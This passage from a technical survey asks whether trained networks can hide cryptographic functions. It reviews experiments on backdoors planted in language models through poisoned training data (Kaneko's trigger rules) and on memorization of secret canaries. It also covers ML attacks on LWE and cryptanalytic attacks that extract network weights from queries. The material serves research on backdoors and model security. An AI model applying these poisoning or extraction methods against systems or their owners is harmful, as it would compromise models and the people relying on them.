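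Kaneko shows that a secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it there. If it is in the weights, it could only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

The proof that the defender can always do this assumes that the training procedure is public except for V and that the defender has labeled examples, including triggers. Finding triggers may be the hardest part in practice, and Kaneko treats it as a separate problem. Like any PAC learner's output, the copy may also miss a secret that shows up on only one input.

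Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. His two rules multiply the numbers by secret weights, add the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. In the easy rule, only one secret position has a nonzero weight. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random, and the accuracy of both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed within two percentage points of chance. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples but did not generalize to new ones. A list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security, and Kaneko attributes the failure to the same lack of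 correlation between possible targets that defeats gradient training on parity.

The theorem is stated only for poisoned data, but the argument also applies when V is a legitimate rule, such as which X-rays show a fracture. Training can reproduce that rule from labels only if the rule is efficiently learnable from such examples.

Applied to ordinary training in this way, the theorem covers what the network learns from the labels, on inputs like those in the training data. It does not cover the network's behavior on other inputs. Nor does it cover a rule that depends on the random starting weights, because the definition requires those weights to be independent of V. A network trained on natural data could in principle have an unobfuscatable function in its behavior on other inputs or in a rule that depends on its starting weights.

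### Other ways a keyed function could get into a network

In the cases discussed so far, training has had to infer a secret from a function's outputs. A network could also come to contain a keyed function if the training data include the key or show the intermediate steps of the computation, or if the network's random starting weights serve as a key.

When the key is in the training data, the argument about breaking the cipher no longer works, because a tester who doesn't know the key cannot produce the same data. Ordinary training data does contain some keys, since programmers sometimes leave them in source code, and language models memorize some of the code they train on. But to contain a keyed function, the network would also have to use the key inside a working cipher, without revealing it to people who ask for it. Training on text prediction rewards a model for reproducing a key that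 appears in a file, but seldom for running the cipher with that key on new inputs.

Showing a learner the intermediate steps of a computation can make a hard function efficiently learnable. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, study a single threshold neuron that reads a string of bits, outputs one more bit, appends it to the string and repeats. They prove that this neuron can simulate any threshold circuit with s gates and n inputs, using on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons from their final answers alone. But learning becomes efficient if every example includes all the intermediate bits, because each bit shows whether a weighted sum reached the threshold. This gives one linear inequality for the weights, and computers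 can solve large systems of linear inequalities quickly.

The same effect appears with gradient training on a task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built from parity. Each example was a set of pictures of lines, and its label was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. With large sets, training on this label alone made no progress in 20,000 steps, while 2,500 steps were enough when each picture also had its own label. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that proving a task hard takes more care when the data include worked steps, because the steps can reveal enough about the target to make it easy to learn.

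Natural data include a lot of step-by-step work, from school arithmetic to published examples of AES with the state after each round. A network might learn the AES procedure from such material, but worked steps do not supply a key that is missing from the data. Learning the cipher with a secret key would require worked steps that use that key, and in AES those steps reveal the key. AES begins by XORing the input with the key, so anyone who sees an input and the first intermediate value can immediately compute the key.

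Random starting weights are the only source of secrets that every ordinary training run has. Nobody chooses them to match an outside function, so the argument about breaking the cipher does not apply to them. Random numbers can also be useful in cryptography without much design. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows this for random projection, a common machine learning step that shortens a list of numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. Some ways of reversing the projection involve lattice problems of the kind that underlie learning with errors. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) builds candidate hash functions from a very simple random network that uses a square wave as its nonlinear function. Finding two inputs with the same output appears hard, but the evidence is a geometric property of the problem, not a proof of security.

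Neither example is a pseudorandom function with a hidden key, and the counterexample needs more than that. E has to encrypt with the same key that Hom and B use to decrypt, and B has to contain the same α and β as C. Random weights will practically never meet these conditions. Training strengthens structures that lower the loss, and it is hard to see how this arrangement would help a network label photographs or predict text. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also points out that cryptographic functions are nearly always carefully designed, and that small changes to an implementation can destroy their security. A network that learned a rough version of D would probably leak its key to anyone who sent enough queries, and would then not defeat obfuscation.

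These are reasons to think the original counterexample is unlikely, but they are not a proof. They are weaker when the attacker may have side information, because pseudorandom behavior on a few inputs is then enough, and separate parts of the function do not have to match. Randomness left over from the starting weights could more plausibly produce this behavior, though nobody has proved that it does.

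### Why no theorem covers the trained class

The theorems on parity and pseudorandom functions concern targets drawn at random from a family chosen to be hard, whereas the targets for the trained class come from natural data. Nobody knows how to describe those natural targets, except to say that training often succeeds on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses lower bounds of this kind to mark where explanations of learning fail or need extra conditions. Such bounds do not predict how training will turn out on a particular set of photographs.

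Learning theory also measures success by average accuracy, which a secret trigger barely affects. D would have just as little effect if it responded only to inputs that begin with a long code and never occur in the data. A proof that a network classifies X-rays correctly, or that it could not have learned a cipher from labels, does not establish how the network behaves on those inputs.

The closest thing to a general statement about ordinary starting weights is Abbe and Sandon's 2020 conjecture that gradient descent from random weights cannot learn a target in polynomially many steps if the average squared correlation between the target and a random network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in n. A proof would remove the need for added noise or specially chosen rounding. But it would still concern whether training can match a given target, and an unobfuscatable function might arise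 in a trained network as a by-product that the labels don't specify.

A proof that training avoids the counterexample would have to show that a trained network has only a negligible probability of containing an unobfuscatable function anywhere in its input space. That would require a mathematical model of natural data that is realistic enough to describe photographs or text and simple enough to use in a proof, and no such model exists yet.

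## Training experiments on the parts of the counterexample

No theorem covers networks trained on natural data, but researchers have trained networks on tasks that resemble parts of the counterexample. Networks easily memorize a secret answer to a particular input, which is most of what the trigger function C does. They learn to imitate a cipher under a hidden key only when the cipher or the key is weak. Nobody appears to have trained a network to compute B, which decrypts its input and outputs α if the result is β.

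### Memorizing a secret answer

A network acquires something like C when it memorizes an example whose answer nobody could work out from the input. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested for this with canaries, made-up secrets added to the training data. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. Given the sentence up to "078-", the network produced the remaining digits. It had only about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text, and they had stopped training before it began to overfit.

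To detect fainter traces, Carlini and colleagues rank every secret they could have planted by the probability the network gives it. If there are N candidates and the planted one has rank r, its exposure is

log2 N − log2 r

For four-digit codes, N is 10,000, so rank 1 gives an exposure of 13.29 and rank 10 gives 9.97. If the network has memorized nothing, the planted code falls about halfway down the list on average, which gives an exposure of about 1, as Jagielski notes in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023).

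Networks can memorize secrets that are as long as those in the counterexample. Carlini and colleagues drew eight words at random from a vocabulary of 267,735 and planted the sequence five times in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The sequence had about 144 bits of randomness, more than the k = 128 of the earlier examples. The researchers trained many networks with different settings, and an attacker could extract the words from the most accurate one. Memorization is weaker when the training data is very large, however. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, a canary planted 10,000 times in a training run of about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10.

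More recent experiments show that repetition matters less than whether the input already contains the answer. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with a made-up customer name and a random four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In one version the question contained the code, and in the other it contained only the word "redacted". They ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, with longer codes that were either visible or masked in a screenshot. Afterwards they measured exposure with the code hidden from the model:

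| Model | Code during training | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hidden | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hidden | 4 | 14.29 | 14.29 |

When the code was visible, the models learned to copy it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped in a different code, the models copied the new one instead in 100% of cases for the bank task and 91.2% for the screenshots. When the code was hidden, a model could reduce its loss only by linking the name to an unrelated number, and that link has the same form as C.

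Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared and on the other training data. For canaries that appeared eight times in GPT-OSS-20B's training with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), median exposure was 3.68 for those in the first fifth of training and 13.29 for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate shrank during training, the early canaries had the higher median, at 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries were equally rare, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often.

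Experimenters planted all of these secrets. The best evidence from natural data comes from Carlini and colleagues, who also extracted credit card numbers from a language model trained on emails from the company Enron. Those numbers were already in the emails.

A network that has memorized a secret still does not quite implement C, which must give no hint of α or β on any other input. In one test with the planted number 281265017, the network's next most likely candidates were near-copies such as 281265117. Carlini and colleagues' extraction method uses only the network's output probabilities, so a simulator with query access could run it too, and a secret it can extract does not defeat obfuscation. A memorized answer to an unguessable input might be safer from extraction, but in these experiments the tester always knew either the input or its format.

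### Finding a hidden key from examples

The program D has to encrypt and decrypt with a key K that is fixed in its weights. If a network is trained on input-output pairs, it has to infer K from them. Learning the parity of a secret subset of the input bits is a simple test of this, with the subset as the key.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trained a one-layer transformer on 100,000 random strings of 64 bits, each labeled with the parity of 32 secret positions. After 350 passes through the data, the network had learned nothing. Its outputs stayed near zero, midway between the two possible answers. Adding layers did not help.

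Kim and Suzuki then supplied intermediate steps. The parity of 32 bits breaks down into 16 parities of two bits each, then 8 parities of those results, and so on, for 31 small parities. The network solved the task when training supplied the correct earlier results and it had to predict only the next one. It failed when it had to build on its own intermediate results, because early errors spoiled the later steps. Without the correct results, it succeeded only when they added a filter that blocked each level until the one below it worked.

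The steps help because each depends on only two values, and gradient descent can learn such a dependence. As with AES, they also reveal the key. Anyone with the examples can check which of the 2,016 pairs of input bits matches each first-level result, and so recover the secret subset without training a network.

A network can also find a hidden key without intermediate steps if the key is sparse enough. The evidence comes from learning with errors (LWE), where each example pairs a list a of n random numbers with b = a·s + e mod q. Here s is the hidden key, also a list of n numbers, and e is a small error. *SALSA* (2022) introduced an attack that trains a transformer to predict b from a, with the same s in every example, and then recovers s from the trained network.

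Suppose s consists of zeros and ones. Adding q/2 to the i-th number in a shifts b by q/2 if s_i is 1, and leaves b unchanged apart from the error if s_i is 0. An attacker can therefore learn s_i by comparing the network's predictions before and after the change, and can recover the whole secret by repeating this for every position.

Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, measured how the difficulty grows with the number of ones in s. They tried three secrets for each number of ones and counted a setting as successful if the attack recovered at least one. The smallest successful runs on unprocessed examples with n = 64 were:

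| Ones in the secret | Possible secrets | Different examples | Times each example was used | Total examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41,664 | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| 4 | 635,376 | 4 million | 4 | 16 million |
| 5 | 7,624,512 | 20 million | 20 | 400 million |
| 6 | 74,974,368 | 50 million | 20 | 1 billion |

In every row, training processed more examples than there were possible secrets, so trying each secret in turn would probably have been easier.

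The attack recovers much larger secrets if other algorithms first simplify the examples. Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with up to 75 ones among 512 positions, which would take about 10^91 attempts by trying every possibility. The preprocessing shrinks the numbers in most positions, which makes those parts of the secret easy to find once the rest is known. The network then only has to find the ones in the positions that remain hard. It found up to 8 there, compared with 3 in earlier work. *TAPAS* (2025), which published datasets for such attacks, tested them only on secrets with 3 or 4 ones in the hard positions.

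These experiments show that gradient training can put a hidden key into a network's weights. But the attack recovers the key using only queries, so a simulator could recover it too. LWE is hard when the secret's entries are spread over all values up to q, and the sparse secrets recovered in these experiments are much easier to find.

### Imitating weak ciphers and generators

Networks have also learned to imitate complete ciphers under a fixed hidden key, though again only weak ones. In *Neural Cryptanalysis*, Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019) trained small networks on inputs and outputs of Hitag2, a cipher used in keyless entry systems for cars. The networks predicted 66% of the output bits correctly after training on about 65,000 input-output pairs, and 98% after training on about a million. By the same measure, Hitag2 was weaker than a 3-round version of DES, a former US encryption standard that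 normally uses 16 rounds. Xiao and colleagues could not reproduce another researcher's claim that a network could learn to decrypt full DES from about 2,000 pairs.

A network that imitates Hitag2 does not defeat obfuscation, because anyone who can query it a million times can train another imitation. For a stronger cipher such as AES, Shamir and colleagues reported only failures.

Some attacks that use neural networks recover a cipher's key without putting the key into the network. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) recounts that Gohr trained a network in 2019 to distinguish real pairs of encrypted messages from random ones. The cipher was Speck32/64, which has 22 rounds and 32-bit blocks. The network that could do this for 8 rounds had learned a statistical flaw in the shortened cipher. Gohr combined it with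 a separate search for the key to attack 11 rounds.

Random number generators allow the difficulty of the test to be varied more gradually. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the last by the rule x → ax + c mod m. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c they had not seen. The networks succeeded for a fixed m of up to 2^32. When m was also new, they succeeded up to 2^16 and needed at least three layers.

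Tao and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer network made its predictions for m = 2,048. When the numbers in the sequence are written in binary, the lowest digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and so on. The network copies the low digits from an earlier point in the sequence and then predicts the higher ones. Its weights contain a general procedure for this kind of generator, and it gets information about a and c from the input sequence. A network computing D would instead need a particular secret key stored in its weights.

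Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators, which scramble the output of linear congruential generators by shifting, rotating and dropping bits. They trained networks with up to about 50 million weights on up to 5 billion numbers. With modulus m = 2^16, a network could predict a sequence with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs, even when each output was a single bit of the generator's hidden state. For one scrambling method, tested up to m = 2^22, the network needed about ½√m outputs to exceed 90% accuracy.

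NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses a generator of this type with m = 2^128. If the same rule held at that size, a network would require about 2^63 outputs, or 9 billion billion, before it could predict the next one. But cryptographers do not treat this generator as secure at any size. A generator whose outputs can be predicted is not pseudorandom, so these experiments cannot show that a network has learned the kind of function required for D.

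### Learning a public procedure

D also needs an encryption and decryption procedure, which does not have to be secret. Networks can learn such procedures, but the result depends heavily on the form of the training examples.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of all the input bits, which has no secret subset. A fraction p of the examples included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. For 50 bits, the networks' accuracy was still at chance after about 10 million examples when p = 0.25, but they learned the task quickly when p = 0.75.

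A short calculation explains why the threshold was near p = 1/3. The networks learn to produce correct long solutions but can only guess the short answers. A short answer equals the first step of the long solution half the time, so long solutions make up a fraction 2p/(1 + p) of the examples that start with that step. A network that always picks the most likely next symbol continues past the first step only if this fraction is above one half, which requires p > 1/3. At p = 0.25 the fraction is 40%, so the network stops after one symbol.

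Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network generates its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%. Long solutions are nearly always correct, while guesses are correct half the time. Keeping only correct solutions would therefore raise the share of long ones from 25% to 40% in a single round, which is above the threshold. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical support for using intermediate steps. Its learning guarantee for the parity of all bits is favorable with the steps and much weaker without them.

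Networks can learn a rough cipher of their own if they receive the key as an input. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), one network encrypted 16-bit messages, a second decrypted them with the same key, and a third was trained to decrypt them without it. Ten of the twenty runs counted as successful, meaning that the second network got at most 0.05 bits wrong on average and the third got at least 6 wrong. Random guessing would get 8 wrong on average, so even in a successful run the third network could do better than chance, which a secure cipher would not allow. The first two networks received the key with each message, so their weights did not have to contain one.

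### Releasing a secret only when a keyed check passes

Without its encryption, B would be another secret-trigger function that outputs α on input β, and the experiments on memorization would cover it.

Networks can also learn to check for several secret strings at once. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko trained language models to give a fixed response only when a text contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. The training data also included texts that contained only some of the strings, paired with other responses. Larger sets required more training examples.

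Encryption makes the task much harder. With a 128-bit random string in each encryption, every bit has 2^128 encrypted forms, so a network cannot memorize which ones to accept and must use the key. The closest experiment tested Kaneko's hard rule from the previous section, which the models failed to learn. Llama 3 8B, for example, gave the response to 30% of new inputs that passed the check and 30% of those that failed it.

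Even a success would not have reproduced B, because the response was a fixed public phrase, not a secret. No published experiment appears to train a network to release a secret only when an encrypted input passes a keyed check. None appears to train a network to perform the functions of E and Hom either, the parts of D that give out α in encrypted form and compute gates on encrypted bits. According to Kaneko, no known cryptographic backdoor got into its network through training labels.

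### What failed and successful runs can show

A training run may fail more because of the training method than because of the task. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 examples of a task with a chain of 16 linked parities. A random answer in the right format is correct about once in 65,536 attempts. Fine-tuning on the examples followed by reinforcement learning failed, and the model earned only the small reward for the right format. When Amani and colleagues instead revealed most of each solution at first and hid more of it as the model improved, the same model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

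Similarly, in the experiments with random number generators, Tao and Barkeshli's networks made almost no progress within the training budget for m of 2^20 or more until the training also included sequences from a smaller generator. In the LWE experiments, training succeeded only when it reused examples. A small network may also be able to represent a solution that training finds only with a larger network or more data. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, prove such a gap for parities of a few bits.

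Failures to learn secure ciphers from their outputs are different, because the argument in the previous section shows that no efficient training method can learn a pseudorandom cipher this way. Nobody appears to have tested whether training on data that include the key or intermediate steps could produce D.

Gradient training can reach certain weights when someone designs the data for that purpose, but natural data may never provide such examples. In the screenshot experiment, canaries that appeared 128 times made up 46% of the training examples. The successful parity experiments supplied intermediate results, and Kaneko's models received thousands of labeled triggers. Ordinary photographs and text contain many arbitrary facts to memorize, so a network could plausibly learn something like C from them, but they are unlikely to contain examples of a program that computes gates on encrypted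 bits.

The table lists the evidence for each part. "None found" means that we found no relevant experiment, which is weaker negative evidence than a failed training attempt.

| Part of the counterexample | Learned from natural data? | Learned from designed data? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret answer to a secret input (C) | In part: credit card numbers from emails, which queries can extract | Mostly: random strings of up to about 144 bits, without proof that queries reveal nothing |
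| Encryption with the key supplied as an input | None found | In part: a weak cipher for 16-bit messages |
| Encryption or a similar function with a weak hidden key | None found | Yes: Hitag2 and sparse LWE secrets |
| Encryption or a similar function with a strong hidden key | None found | No: AES and Kaneko's hard rule |
| Handing out encrypted bits and computing gates on them (E and Hom) | None found | None found |
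| Check for unencrypted secret strings | None found | Yes: sets of up to ten strings |
| Check on encrypted bits that releases a secret (B) | None found | None found |
| All parts together, with matching α, β and key | None found | None found |

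## Reconstructing trained networks from their answers

Even if training can put a secret into a network, people who query the network might be able to recover it. Research on model extraction tests how much they can recover. If an attacker could rebuild every network in a trained class exactly and efficiently from its answers, the class would trivially escape the impossibility theorem, because an obfuscator could publish the rebuilt network. Attackers have come close to this for small networks of one simple design, but for language models they have produced useful imitations, which is a much weaker result.

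### Reading weights from changes in slope

A ReLU unit is off when its total input is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, so its slope changes only where a unit switches. An attacker who sees the network's raw numerical outputs can find such a point by comparing the slopes at the two ends of a line segment in the input space. If the slopes differ, a unit switches in between, and the attacker can locate the point by repeatedly halving the segment.

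Suppose one unit in the first layer computes ReLU(3x1 − 4x2 + 1), and the output layer multiplies its value by 2. The attacker has found the switching point X = (1, 1), where the total is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. For a small step ε in a direction Δ, the attacker computes

[ f(X + εΔ) + f(X − εΔ) − 2f(X) ] / ε

The rest of the network is linear near X, so its contributions cancel. What remains is 2 × |3Δ1 − 4Δ2|, and three directions are enough to read it:

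| Direction Δ | Result |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 2 |

The first two results show that the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The third shows that the weights have opposite signs, because matching signs would have given 14. The total is zero at (1, 1), which gives the constant. The attacker never learns the overall scale but does not need it, because tripling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the function unchanged.

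The attacker still doesn't know on which side of the switching point the unit is on, because a unit that computes ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2 − 1) would have produced the same three numbers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, settled this by computing two inputs that leave the totals of all the other units in the layer unchanged. One input raises the unit's total and the other lowers it, and the network's output stays the same on the side where the unit is off. Such inputs generally exist only if the layers do not get wider from one to the next. In layers wider than the one before, the attacker had to try every combination of signs.

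Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and use them as the inputs to the second layer. If a first-layer unit is off at a switching point of a second-layer unit, it outputs zero, and the attacker can't learn the weight connecting the two units from that point. The attacker therefore combines several switching points of the same second-layer unit. To tell which points belong together, the attacker works out a candidate set of weights at each one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that points from the same unit in the current layer give matching candidates, while points from deeper layers rarely do. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving linear equations.

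### Results with raw outputs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and constants), trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003, on every input. Exact learnability requires a bound that covers every input, but this one still leaves the last digits of the output undetermined.

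The number of queries grew only polynomially with the size of the network, but the running time could grow exponentially because the attack searched through combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 of these. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the exhaustive search with methods that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. The target was a network for classifying small color photographs, with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

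The main new idea was a small change of input, called a wiggle, that moves the total of one unit much more than the totals of the others. In a layer of 256 units, the others move only about a sixteenth as much. The output usually changes more when the chosen unit is on, so the attacker compares the output changes on both sides of many switching points and takes a majority vote. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vote sometimes gets a sign wrong. The recovery of each layer depends on the layers before it, so one uncorrected error can ruin the rest.

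### Results with labels alone

Many services return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The attacker can still use the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. The attacker finds a point on this boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a "cat" input and a "dog" input, then takes small steps around the point to measure the boundary's orientation. Next, the attacker moves along the boundary until it bends, which happens where a unit switches. The orientations before and after the bend give information about that unit's weights, much as the change in slope did.

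*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that rebuilds ReLU networks in this way. The attack handled networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of units. In 2025 Carlini, Shamir and three co-authors proposed a version that they said ran in polynomial time.

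*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) challenged that claim. The attack has to find inputs at which each unit switches, and the claim assumes that polynomially many queries are enough. In trained networks with high accuracy, Ito and colleagues found units that stayed on or stayed off through many queries. For some units, the number of queries needed to see a switch grows exponentially with depth. The attacker can leave out a unit that is always off, since it has no effect on the output, but a unit that is always on affects every later layer, and leaving it out causes errors that stop the attack.

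They also proposed a remedy. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the unit's weights combine with those of the next layer. The attacker can measure the combined effect at the next layer's switching points. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the units that seemed always on or always off stay that way. Ito and colleagues estimate that the probability of an exception is exponentially small.

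Such a rare exception wouldn't matter in ordinary use, but the secret-trigger function C consists entirely of one. Its hidden unit is off on every string of bits except α. Suppose α has 128 bits, 64 of them ones, and an attacker tests the unit with inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The unit would be on for about one input in 80 million, and far more rarely if the network first cleaned up its inputs as the hand-built version does. The attacker would probably conclude that the unit is always off and drop it.

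In September 2026 the same researchers ran a complete attack on trained networks using only labels, described in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). They first had to find a better way to determine the signs. The 2025 attack follows the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and compares how soon a unit in a later layer switches, which takes 100 to 1,000 bends for each unit. Carlini, Shamir and their co-authors had tested it on trained networks only by reading the network's internal values directly.

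The new method needs no further queries. The boundary's orientation contains the unit's own weights as an extra term only on the side of a bend where the unit is on. The overlap between the orientation and the recovered weights therefore varies more on that side, and about 50 bends are enough to see the difference. In a test with all the other information supplied exactly, the method got 506 of 510 signs right.

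For the complete attack, Ito and colleagues trained four networks, two on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Each network had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and about 14,000 parameters. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

| Source | What the attacker sees | Largest network | Cost | Accuracy of the copy |
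|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw outputs | 100,000 parameters | 3 million queries | Error at most 2^−25 on all inputs |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Raw outputs | 1.2 million parameters | 30 minutes for the step that replaces the exhaustive search | Parameters to arbitrarily high precision |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Labels | 100,000 parameters | Several hours on one core | Functionally equivalent |
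| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Raw outputs, with the architecture unknown | 55,000 parameters | 8 to 14 million queries | Error below 2^−25 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 14,000 parameters | 5 billion queries for four layers, 106 billion for six | Same label on at least 98.5% of random inputs |

Extraction takes far more queries when the attacker sees only labels. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter, while the 2026 attack on six-layer networks used about 7.5 million.

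### Conditions that real networks rarely meet

These attacks assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers, including ones that no image would contain, and that the network computes with 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the attacks do not apply to the larger image classifiers they studied, which use 16-bit numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding hides the tiny differences that the attacker has to measure.

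Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with much more than query access, who could measure without noise how many bits changed inside the processor at each step of the calculation. Fewer than ten such recordings are enough to find an AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier, partly because rounding often makes two neighboring weights give the same result. The attacker needed only 5,000 recordings to make a copy that classified images as accurately as the original.

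Until recently, attackers also needed to know the number of layers and the width of each. Shen and colleagues removed this requirement by guessing each layer's width and checking the guess against the recovered weights. For example, if the guess for one layer is three units too large, the weights recovered in the next layer end in three zeros. Their largest example had two hidden layers of 64 units.

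Whether an attack works also depends on the network's shape. Chen, Dong and colleagues extended the attack to PReLU units, which shrink negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. They found that attacks based on changes in slope, including the one from 2020, do not work on networks whose layers get much wider from one to the next. Nearly all the successful attacks have been on fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Language models have a different structure and usually far more parameters.

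### Attempts on the parts of a language model

Many language models contain gated linear units, which multiply the results of two sets of weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) describes an attack that copies blocks built from these units. Shi and Fu took single blocks out of the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma and queried them with inputs of their choice. For six Qwen blocks computed in high precision, the copy's median error was below 0.001%. In four experiments with ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy matched every stored weight.

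A customer of a language model cannot query a block in this way, because earlier layers determine what goes into the block and later layers transform what comes out. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs is an unsolved problem. They also mention an earlier attack that recovered the last layer of a commercial language model through its public interface, up to a change of coordinates, but the layers between the first and the last still cannot be recovered.

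### Logit rank

An attacker can also ignore the weights and try to learn how the model behaves. The most developed theory of this approach uses a property called logit rank, which *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) introduced. A token's logit is its log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary.

Any set of histories (possible beginnings of a text) and set of futures (possible continuations) gives a matrix with one row for each history h and one column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the model's logit for z after the text h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if every such matrix has rank at most d. Each row is then a weighted sum of the same d rows, so d numbers capture everything about a history that affects what the model writes next.

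Real models have low logit rank only approximately. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, say that a model has ε-approximate logit rank d if matrices of rank d match its logits to within ε on average. The average is over histories and futures that the model tends to produce, each ending in a random token.

They measured this on OLMo2-1b, a small open language model. They generated 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens, built the matrix, and computed how well matrices of rank d could approximate it, for d from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. It hardly changed when they used only a half or a quarter of the entries, which suggests that the same pattern holds for the full matrix, which is far too large to compute.

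The theorem concerns an attacker who can submit any text and see the logits of the next token. If the model has ε-approximate logit rank d, an algorithm can learn a copy in polynomial time. The total variation distance between the copy and the original is at most a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of texts. Queries are essential because even models of logit rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random samples.

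The distance grows with d, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small enough to compensate. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues requires ε to be about 1/d^C for some large constant C. The table below compares the measured trend with this condition at C = 1, which is milder than the theorem requires. Both columns are scaled to equal 1 at rank 1.

| Rank d | Error on the measured trend, 1/d^0.1 | Error allowed if C = 1 |
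|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |

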